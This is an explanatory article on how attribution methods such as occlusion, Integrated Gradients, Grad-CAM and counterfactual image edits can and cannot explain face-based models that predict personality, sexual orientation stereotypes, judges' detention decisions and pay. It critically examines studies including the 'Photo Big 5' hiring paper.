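Occlusion and Integrated Gradients can give different results even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a model adds 0.10 × min(1, F + H) to predicted openness, where F and H measure how clearly the face and the hair indicate that someone is a woman. Both are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image. Occluding either region alone doesn't change the prediction, because the other region is enough to keep the full 0.10, so both occlusion scores are 0. Integrated Gradients fades in the two regions together. The prediction rises until each is half visible and then stays flat, so each region gets 0.05.

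Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs of objects and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the image's parts identically. They take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful to the model, because the correlations for three earlier methods were only 0.168 to 0.220. But 0.254 is still weak, so an analyst who switched from one method to the other should expect a different ranking.

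### Different traits, nearly the same map

In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used activation maps to compare traits. Their model predicts apparent types in the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular scheme with four either-or dimensions: introversion or extraversion, sensing or intuition, feeling or thinking, and judging or perceiving. The labels come from votes on the Personality Database website. Voters presumably knew many of the people pictured from films or interviews, so the labels reflect more than facial appearance.

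The researchers trained the model on 568,675 face crops of 3,092 people and tested it on pictures of 216 people. After they combined the predictions for all of a person's pictures, the model was right 71% of the time on average across the four dimensions.

They then made maps with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that calculates a separate gradient weight for each position. They combined these into one map for each of the eight traits and correlated every pair. Most correlations were above 0.90, and the lowest was 0.84, between feeling and thinking. For every trait, most of the activity was around the eyes, nose and mouth, so location barely distinguishes one trait from another.

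A simple model shows how much room these correlations leave for differences. Suppose each trait's map is the sum of a pattern that all traits share, with variance C across positions, and a pattern of its own, with variance D. If the individual patterns are unrelated, two maps have a correlation of

r = C / (C + D).

A correlation of 0.90 means that a trait's own pattern accounts for 10% of the variance in its map, and 0.84 means 16%. The shared pattern may have little to do with personality. Any network given aligned faces is likely to be more active in the middle of the image than at the edges, which is enough to make two maps correlate. Chen and colleagues partly address this by contrasting the maps of opposing traits, which removes the shared pattern. They found shifts in emphasis within the same facial areas, not separate areas for each trait.

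Maps for opposing traits correlated somewhat less than maps for other pairs, which may be partly due to the method. A feature that raises the output for "feeling" will often lower the output for "thinking". Because Grad-CAM++ keeps only positive evidence, that feature would appear on one map but not the other.

Güçlütürk and colleagues found that covering the background had opposite effects on extraversion and conscientiousness. This is consistent with the high correlations, because a map that shows only where the network responds could look identical for both traits. Two traits can also depend on different features in the same place, such as the width of the mouth and the colour of the lips.

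### Hair in images altered to look gay or straight

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) used Integrated Gradients to study stereotypes in image generators. They gave 1,002 computer-generated faces to a Google model and an OpenAI model, with instructions to make each person look gay or straight and also Hispanic, Black, White or Asian. The instructions ruled out flags, symbols and other people.

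New classifiers distinguished the "gay" images from the "straight" ones with an accuracy of 0.83 to 0.88. Control classifiers trained to distinguish two random halves of the same group reached only 0.50 to 0.53, about the same as guessing. The generators therefore gave the two groups systematically different looks, but this is not evidence about the faces of gay and straight people.

To locate the differences, Datta and colleagues trained another classifier on features from CLIP, a network that had learned from images and their captions. They calculated pixel scores with Integrated Gradients and combined them within eight parsed regions:

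| Images | Skin | Hair | Neck | Mouth | Nose, eyes, eyebrows and ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female-presenting, "gay" | 0.354 | 0.487 | 0.093 | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| Female-presenting, "straight" | 0.367 | 0.485 | 0.085 | 0.006 | 0.058 |
| Male-presenting, "gay" | 0.521 | 0.272 | 0.134 | 0.005 | 0.068 |
| Male-presenting, "straight" | 0.584 | 0.220 | 0.113 | 0.005 | 0.078 |

In female-presenting images, hair has almost the same share for both classes. This could mean that hair separates the classes very well or that it doesn't separate them at all, because the shares have no sign. Suppose positive contributions push the classifier towards "gay" and negative ones towards "straight":

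| | Hair in "gay" images | Other regions in "gay" images | Hair in "straight" images | Other regions in "straight" images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair separates the classes | +0.49 | +0.51 | −0.49 | −0.51 |
| Hair doesn't separate them | +0.49 | +0.51 | +0.49 | −0.51 |

Hair accounts for 0.49 of the total size in all four combinations. In the first row, it pushes the two groups in opposite directions, but in the second it pushes both towards "gay", and only the other regions separate them. Signed scores would distinguish these cases, as would covering the hair and recording whether the output rises or falls.

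Datta and colleagues emphasise that hair has a much larger share in female-presenting images than in male-presenting ones, and link this to the stereotype that lesbians have short hair. The generators may well follow that stereotype, but the larger share is weak evidence that they do, since women's hair usually covers more of the image.

The table also leaves out the background, which the researchers tested separately by cropping every image to a fixed margin around the face and repeating the comparison. Accuracy was 0.85 for "gay" against "straight" and 0.52 for the controls, about the same as with whole images. A classifier therefore does not need the background to tell the groups apart, although one trained on whole images might still use it. The crop keeps the lighting on the face and probably some of the hair.

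A test of expression shows that a small share can be misleading. In a subset of the images from OpenAI's model, the width and opening of the mouth differed clearly between the two groups. When Datta and colleagues kept only the middle 60% of images by mouth opening, accuracy was 0.72, which is well above chance but low enough to suggest that expression helps the classifier. Yet the mouth's share never exceeded 0.007. The mouth is small, and a smile also changes the cheeks, which count as skin.

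### Using occlusion to check an activation map

None of these results includes an occlusion test of the mapped regions. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025) ran such a test in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, on the kind of face-recognition networks that many trait models build on.

A face-recognition network has no class score to explain, so the researchers calculated gradients from the cosine similarity between the descriptors of two photographs of the same person. Cosine similarity is 1 when two descriptors point in the same direction. The researchers made maps for nine networks and 1,000 celebrities, and used a parser to count how many activated pixels fell in each region.

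The ranking of regions depended on how many pixels were counted. With all activated pixels, the nose accounted for 8% to 12%, depending on the network, and hair for 8% to 13%. With only the most activated 1% of pixels, the nose rose to between 19% and 30%, while hair fell to between 3% and 8%. The shares also varied by layer. In one network, the parser's general "face" category, which excludes features such as the nose and eyes, accounted for 41% of the activation in the first layer and 59% in a later one.

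For the occlusion test, Borsukiewicz and colleagues blackened the most activated pixels and compared the drop in similarity with the drop from blackening random pixels:

| Pixels blackened | Drop with the map's pixels | Drop with random pixels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.028 | 0.003 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.115 | 0.029 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.337 | 0.167 | 2 |

Similarity before occlusion averaged about 0.47, so blackening 1% of the pixels removed roughly a quarter of it. This is good evidence that the map finds pixels that matter, but weaker evidence that it reveals how a particular network works, because many of the random pixels used for comparison fall on hair or background. A rule as simple as "blacken the middle of the face" might do nearly as well as the map. The researchers also made the masks with just one of the nine networks, and the masks worked on all of them. They see this as a sign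 that the important areas are similar across networks, but it could also mean that the map mostly picks out areas that any face network would need. The drop in similarity was largest for the network that produced the masks, so the map probably contains some information specific to that network.

The test also provides little information about the regional percentages. To check whether the nose matters more than hair, the researchers would have to cover equal areas of each.

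### Planting a known cue

If nobody knows what the network uses, agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network so that they know what it uses.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly reassigned the species labels on photographs of similar-looking birds, so the birds no longer predicted the labels. Then they altered every image that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the colours. A network that labels new images almost perfectly must be using the alteration, because nothing else in the images is informative.

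Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. A correct map of these networks would put nearly all of its importance inside the altered area, but none of the five methods did so consistently. The best method, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, put 69% of the importance inside areas that covered 40% of the image. A random map would put 40% there. The other methods included Grad-CAM and LIME, but the test didn't include Integrated Gradients or hiding one region at a time.

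The random labels are essential. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier test in which the background always matched the animal. They found that a network trained on those images could be accurate with either the background or the animal alone, so a map of such a network that highlights the animal may be correct.

Sarridis and colleagues tested their Grad-CAM region scores on faces, but without random labels. They trained networks to predict gender or age from celebrity photographs, chosen so that one other attribute matched the target in 99% of cases. For example, 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men didn't. The table gives the rank of the matching region among 19:

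| Planted attribute | Rank when predicting gender | Rank when predicting age |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 1 | 1 |
| Lipstick | 1 | 1 |
| Necklace | 2 | 1 |
| Blond hair | 3 | 2 |
| Earrings | 5 | 1 |
| Eyeglasses | 6 | 3 |

The average rank of 2.25 is encouraging. The low rank of eyeglasses is hard to interpret because a network can recognise gender without them. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure whether Grad-CAM missed the cue or the network didn't rely on it. When they planted two attributes at once, the higher-ranked region had an average rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67. They suggest that the network learns the easier cue and neglects the other.

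Face recognition offers another test with a known answer. In the "inpainting game" of *Explainable Face Recognition* (2020), software redraws one region, such as the nose, until the face counts as a different person. Only that region differs between the two versions, so a good map should highlight it and little else. According to *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024), such a test requires thousands of edited images.

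A coloured border would be a simple way to test these methods on a trait model. An analyst could shuffle the extraversion ratings among the First Impressions clips and add a border to each frame that is redder for higher shuffled ratings. A network that predicts the shuffled ratings of new clips must be using the border, so the border should get nearly all of the importance. The analyst could also measure the error of occlusion by covering the face with grey. The face is unrelated to the shuffled ratings, so if the predictions shift consistently, the likely cause is the grey itself. A second border in random colours would show whether a method highlights conspicuous things that don't help the prediction.

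Even a method that passes may not help an analyst who doesn't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes tests on medical images, including X-rays with a small tag that a network had learned to associate with prepubescent children. The maps often failed to reveal planted cues to someone unaware of them, and sometimes highlighted cues that a normal network didn't use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some methods. It compares explanations of networks trained with and without a planted cue, which doesn't require knowing the cue in advance.

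### Repeating the map with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose a test that needs no new dataset. They replace a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or in stages, and make the saliency map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks like the original, the original can't reveal much about what the trained network learned.

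According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Grad-CAM passes because its maps change a lot. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a more detailed one, fails because it mostly traces edges in the image. Yet Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation with occlusion in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, at 0.261. Relatively good agreement with occlusion therefore does not guarantee that a map depends on what the network has learned.

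The results for Integrated Gradients are disputed. The textbook describes its performance as unconvincing, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the rank correlation between the new map and the original falls to about zero as soon as the last layer's weights are randomized.

A two-pixel model suggests how both could be right. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with x₁ = 10, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients gives the pixels attributions of 10w₁ and w₂. If the weights are drawn at random from the same normal distribution around zero, the first pixel gets the larger attribution in absolute value 94% of the time because it is brighter, but the sign of that attribution is random. A map of absolute values therefore still shows the outline of the image, while a signed map has no consistent relation to the image. Occlusion with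 a fill of 0 gives the same two numbers in this model, so it also needs a random-weight test.

Unsigned region shares are especially likely to mislead, because a large region that differs strongly from the baseline can get a large share even from a network that has learned nothing. Datta and colleagues don't report a random-weight test, but one would be easy to add. They trained a single layer on top of CLIP and kept CLIP's weights fixed, so an analyst could first randomise that layer alone. If hair in female-presenting images still received about 0.48 of the attribution, the share would have little to do with the difference between "gay" and "straight" images. If the share stayed at about 0.48 after the analyst randomised CLIP too, the area and brightness of the hair would probably be enough to explain it.

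## What an important region does not explain

Suppose covering a speaker's mouth with grey lowers their predicted extraversion from 0.60 to 0.54, while control patches of the same size and shape barely change it. The score depends on something about the mouth, but the 0.06 drop doesn't show what. It could be a smile, lipstick, a beard, or a sign of the speaker's age or gender. It could also be the sharpness of the image, because lips and teeth have fine edges that disappear in a blurred picture.

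*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as the difference between "where" and "what". Attribution methods locate the part of the image that matters, but people have to guess which feature there matters, and they may guess wrong. Güçlütürk and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own results. Using smaller regions doesn't solve the problem, because lipstick and a smile occupy the same pixels. Comparing speakers who smile with speakers who don't helps only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If women in the clips smile more often than men and also wear more lipstick, the comparison mixes the effects of smiling, lipstick and gender.

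### Gender, age and attractiveness as proxies

A network could use the mouth as a proxy, or stand-in, for gender. It could detect a speaker's gender from lips, stubble and make-up and adjust the extraversion score accordingly, regardless of the speaker's expression.

A model can predict the First Impressions ratings more accurately by using this kind of shortcut. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues, 2019) compared the ratings with five attributes of the speakers, using other networks to estimate age, attractiveness and expression. The paper reversed the dataset's neuroticism scale, so a high score in the table means more neurotic.

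| Attribute | Pattern in the ratings |
|---|---|
| Gender | Women score higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and lower on neuroticism |
| Ethnicity | African American speakers score lower than white and Asian speakers on almost every trait except neuroticism |
| Age | Conscientiousness rises with age, while openness and extraversion fall from the 33–45 group onwards |
| Attractiveness | People with high ratings look more attractive on average, except for neuroticism |
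| Expression | Happy expressions are more common among people with high openness, extraversion and agreeableness |

Some of these differences are large enough to help a network. Among white speakers, who make up 86% of the dataset, the average extraversion rating is 0.51 for women and 0.44 for men, with a standard deviation of about 0.145 within each group. Suppose a model detects only gender and returns the average for that gender. With equal numbers of women and men, its correlation with the ratings is

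r = √[B / (B + W)],

where B is the variance between the two averages, 0.035² = 0.0012, and W is the variance within each group, 0.145² = 0.021. This gives a correlation of 0.23 for a model that treats all women alike and all men alike.

An average occlusion score could easily miss the effect of gender, because the changes in women's and men's scores cancel out. If the model returns 0.475 when it can't detect gender, hiding every sign of gender lowers each woman's score by 0.035 and raises each man's by the same amount.

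Pérez Principi and colleagues also trained a network on video frames, then made versions that each took one of the attributes as an extra input. Adding facial expression improved accuracy for all five traits. Adding gender helped moderately with four traits but lowered accuracy for extraversion, and adding ethnicity slightly lowered the average. The differences were tiny, with an average accuracy of 0.9152 for the version with expression and 0.9167 for the best combination, which also included sound.

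These results measure how much an attribute label improves predictions when added to the frames, not how much the network depends on that attribute. The frames already show the speaker's gender, so a network that relied heavily on gender might gain nothing from a separate label.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for proxies in a different kind of model, one that predicts from a mug shot whether a judge will jail a defendant before trial. Demographic features, skin colour and four impressions familiar from psychology, such as trustworthiness, together explained 22.3% of the variation in the model's predictions. Controlling for all of these barely reduced the model's ability to predict the judges' decisions. Most of what the model had learned was therefore something else, which a list of familiar proxies would not have included.

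### The model, the judge and the defendant

Ludwig and Mullainathan's model also illustrates why a map centred on the face doesn't show that faces reveal character. The mug shot alone accounted for a quarter to nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. The detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted risk of detention than for the quarter with the lowest. The gap in detention rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

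An occlusion map of this model would presumably centre on the face. But Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that the mug shot predicts judges' decisions rather than defendants' behaviour. They associate the claim that it predicts defendants' behaviour with phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the skull, and tentatively attribute the face's predictive power to errors by judges. If they are right, the model's predictions depend on the face because judges' decisions do, even though the face is a poor guide to how the defendant will behave.

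The same reasoning applies to models of apparent personality, which learn from strangers' impressions. Self-reported trait labels come from the person in the picture, but grooming, expression and camera angle also affect the face region, an issue raised in the dispute over sexual-orientation models.

A general finding about a model may also be wrong for a particular person. *Cluster Paths* (2025) shows four attribution methods applied to a network's predictions for four celebrity portraits. The attribution maps highlight mostly hair in the two portraits that the network classified correctly, but the eyes, nose and mouth in the two that it misclassified. Four images can't establish a pattern, but they show how an average dominated by correct predictions could give the wrong explanation to people who were misclassified and so have reason to complain.

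A job applicant who asks why a model gave them a low score needs region scores for their own video. Even these show only how the predicted score depends on each region. If covering the applicant's mouth raises their score by 0.04, they still don't know whether smiling more or shaving would raise it.

### Occlusion as an experiment

Occlusion still has an important advantage over comparing different people, who differ in many ways. The original and occluded images differ only in the replaced pixels, so the change in score is the causal effect of that replacement on that model's output. This holds even if the trait labels are meaningless, because it is a claim about the model alone.

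Even this limited causal claim can expose a problem. Suppose the seller of a video-interview tool claims that the room doesn't affect applicants' scores. An analyst covers one applicant's bookcase with grey, and predicted conscientiousness falls from 0.66 to 0.58. The analyst then replaces the bookcase with a real plain wall, and the score is 0.59. The seller's claim is false for this applicant, whether the model responds to the books, the colour of the shelves or the clutter.

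It is harder to show that the room never affects a model's scores than to show that it sometimes does. One clear change in an applicant's score when the room is covered is enough to show that it does, but a negligible change for one applicant is little evidence about the next.

### Editing one feature

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an image and leaves the rest as it was. For a smile, the effect is

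e = f(x with a smile) − f(x with a neutral expression).

Both images contain a complete mouth, so the comparison avoids grey patches and tests a feature instead of a region. In the opening example, changing the smile to a neutral expression might lower the score from 0.60 to 0.55, while removing the lipstick might leave it at 0.60. The smile would then be the more likely explanation. The effects of the edits needn't add up to the occlusion score of 0.06, because the grey patch covers the whole mouth and features can interact.

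Mosaffa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation*, went from finding important regions to finding which features in them mattered. Their model predicts which of 20 news outlets published a picture of a politician, rather than a trait. Its inputs are the picture, the article's title and details such as the date. They collected 287,275 pictures from searches for 30 US politicians, covering 2011 to 2021, and kept the 63,188 that showed the intended politician's face and no other. The model predicted the right outlet 44% of the time, compared with 17% without the pictures and 5% for guessing.

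They first made Grad-CAM maps for a *Washington Post* picture of Donald Trump. In the part of the network that processes the face, the map highlighted the mouth. They then used an image generator to add a smile, which made the activity around the mouth stronger and more widespread. Both maps centred on the mouth, but the predictions were very different:

| Outlet | Original picture | With a smile |
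|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 31.0% | 3.3% |
| *Newsmax* | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| *Daily Mail* | 2.9% | 21.0% |
| *ABC News* | 2.6% | 1.7% |

Mosaffa and colleagues measure the effect of a smile on the choice between outlets A and B as a change in log-odds:

ln[p(A | smile) / p(B | smile)] − ln[p(A | neutral) / p(B | neutral)].

This picture gives a difference of 1.84 + 2.37 = 4.2 between the *Daily Mail* and the *Washington Post*, which is an extreme case. The average difference for Republican politicians between three Republican-leaning outlets and three Democratic-leaning ones was 0.88. Trump also looked unhappy, almost angry, in the original, so the edit removed a scowl as well as adding a smile. For their main results, the researchers started from three neutral pictures of each politician.

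An analyst who edits a chosen feature, such as the smile, can only discover that feature's effects. Ludwig and Mullainathan avoided choosing a feature in advance by altering mug shots in whatever way most changed a model's predicted chance of detention. They then showed people pairs of altered faces and asked them to guess which face had the higher predicted chance. With feedback, the participants' accuracy rose to nearly 70%. Many of them said the faces differed in grooming. The researchers then made new pairs that didn't differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a heavier face. Other people rated real mug shots for both features, and the ratings correlated with the model's predictions.

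Having independent participants interpret the altered faces matters because researchers may find what they expect. But even a feature that people agree on may combine several features, as "well-groomed" covers hair, beard and skin.

### When an edit changes too much

Image generators learn which features tend to occur together, so editing one often changes others. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports that edits to a smile, eye colour or hair often also change the clothing, background or lighting. In *CAD-VAE* (2025), some edits to gender also add make-up to women and a moustache to men. If such an edit changes a trait score, the make-up or moustache may account for the whole change.

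Image generators sometimes barely make the requested edit. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generator that fails to add a beard to a woman's face because its training images include few bearded women, and instead returns an image much like the original. An analyst who didn't inspect that image might conclude that the trait model ignores beards. When the same generator changes whether someone looks male, it can remove make-up but keep long hair, which both men and women have in the training data.

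It isn't clear what an edit should change if it is meant to alter only gender. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) had people check edited faces against guidelines covering ten attributes. The guidelines had to allow changes in make-up, although make-up isn't a sex characteristic, because the checkers would otherwise have rejected images for those changes alone. Make-up should change if the analyst wants to know how the model treats women as they usually appear in photographs, but not if the aim is to isolate the shape of the face.

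*DoubleGen* (2025) calls it naive to train a generator only on smiling people and compare its faces with ordinary ones, because people who smile in photographs may differ from the rest in other ways. Its method accounts for 31 other attributes.

Mosaffa and colleagues checked their edits for side effects by comparing the brightness and colourfulness of the pictures before and after adding smiles. They found no significant difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This result is reassuring, but the test is not very sensitive. If they tested all 90 pairs of pictures, the gap would have to exceed about 0.20 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a smile edit that brightened every picture by almost half a standard deviation. Measuring the change within each pair would detect much smaller shifts.

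Control edits can help, as control masks do for occlusion. Suppose an edit that adds a smile also brightens the image, and predicted extraversion rises by 0.050. The analyst brightens the original by the same amount without adding a smile, and the score rises by 0.015. If the two effects add, the smile accounts for the other 0.035. The analyst can also copy only the edited face back into the original picture, which keeps the room and clothes fixed but may leave a visible seam.

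### The Photo Big 5 study

The distinction between a region, a feature and a person's character matters in hiring. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) computed personality scores from the LinkedIn pictures of 96,000 MBA graduates. They report that these scores, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predict school rank, pay and career advancement. They also find that people tend to enter occupations that value their predicted traits, and earn more when their occupation matches those traits.

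The scores come from an updated version of Kachur and colleagues' model, which was trained on people's own questionnaire answers. The MBA graduates didn't take a personality test, as Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, points out. The study therefore can't show how well the model measures their personalities.

Pay is also an estimate. According to the 2025 draft by Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, the data company Revelio Labs calculated it from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two graduates who match on all of these get the same estimate, even if one negotiated a much higher salary.

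The researchers combined each person's five scores into one, weighting each by how strongly it predicted pay, then compared the top and bottom fifths of the resulting ranking. The top fifth's predicted pay in their first job after graduation was 8.4% higher for men and 11.8% higher for women. After controls for school, race, age, attractiveness and properties of the picture, the gaps were 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women.

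Because the weights come from the same pay data, this gap would be positive even for five columns of random numbers. Its typical size would be about

2.8 × σ × √(5/n),

where n is the number of people, σ is the standard deviation of log pay and 2.8 is the distance in standard deviations between the average of the top fifth and that of the bottom fifth. With σ at roughly 0.5, chance alone would give gaps of about 1% for the 70,593 men and 2% for the 26,316 women. The reported gaps are clearly larger. But in a smaller sample from leading schools, which the researchers used to control for grades and test scores, chance would typically give a gap of about 20% for the 217 women. The reported gap there was 16%, so the women's result says little about whether the scores add anything to grades.

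### What the image checks rule out

Guenzel and colleagues controlled for blur, glasses, facial expression, lighting adjustments, apparent age and the probability of retouching. They also ran two tests of whether the scores depend on which picture is used.

One test used laboratory photographs of 65 people with different expressions, including neutral and happy ones. For every trait, the variance in scores within people was less than a third of the variance between people. The researchers conclude that smiling makes little difference, but the effect could still be considerable. If half of the pictures showed a smile, and smiling raised everyone's score by 0.9 of the standard deviation between people, the variance within people would still be less than a third of the variance between them. The average difference between each person's smiling and neutral pictures would be more informative,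 because it would measure the effect of a smile without any risk that an image generator had changed something else.

The other test compared LinkedIn pictures with school directory pictures of the same 273 people, taken eight years earlier on average. A 0.10 difference in the directory score was associated with a 0.057 to 0.069 difference in the LinkedIn score, depending on the trait. The scores therefore probably don't mostly reflect the lighting or backdrop of a single picture. But the test doesn't show whether they reflect bone structure or something else that lasts, such as ethnicity, a hairstyle or a habit of wearing glasses.

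The researchers also fitted lines that had to pass through zero, and report slopes of 0.93 to 0.96. These sound impressive but mean very little. The scores average about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, and two completely unrelated sets of such scores would give a slope of

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.12²) = 0.95.

The controls don't include clothing, hairstyle, make-up or background. These features may be only weakly linked to personality. According to the retailer Galaxus's magazine, a researcher named Härtel compared 21 features of profile pictures, including clothing, beards and background, with questionnaire scores and found only very weak correlations. But a feature that is weakly linked to personality can still predict pay. For example, professional portraits in suits may be more common in well-paid industries. Occlusion would be a good way to test whether the collar, hair or backdrop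 affects the Photo Big 5, and it would take little compute even for thousands of pictures.

### What a region map could settle about hiring

| Question about using the scores to hire | What occlusion could contribute |
|---|---|
| Does an applicant's score depend on their backdrop, collar or glasses? | A direct test |
| Does it depend on their smile or their age? | The region involved, but not the feature |
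| Do scores differ between ethnic groups? | Nothing; this requires comparing the groups' scores |
| Does the score agree with the applicant's own answers? | Nothing; this requires questionnaires |
| Do people with high scores do the job better? | Nothing; this requires data on performance |

A region map also could not explain why the scores predict pay. The face may reveal personality traits that employers reward, or employers, like the judges, may respond to faces directly. The model could rely on the same pixels in both cases. Gizmodo compared the study to phrenology, and a map centred on the face would neither support nor refute that charge.

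In the men's results with all controls except school, one standard deviation of predicted extraversion goes with 1.4% higher pay. Kachur and colleagues' predictions of men's extraversion correlated with the men's questionnaire answers at only 0.187. If the link to pay ran entirely through self-reported extraversion, one standard deviation of self-reported extraversion would have to go with about 1.4% / 0.187 = 7.5% higher pay. This estimate is rough because it ignores the other four traits and assumes that the model works equally well on MBA graduates. Researchers could check it by giving a few thousand graduates the questionnaire. If the true figure were much smaller, most of the link would have to come from something else in the picture.

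Guenzel and colleagues say they don't advocate using the scores to screen applicants. They describe such screening as statistical discrimination based on features that people can't easily change, and add that it could penalise someone whose personality has changed but whose face hasn't. A map that shows no reliance on clothes or background strengthens this objection, because applicants can change those much more easily than the width of their jaw.
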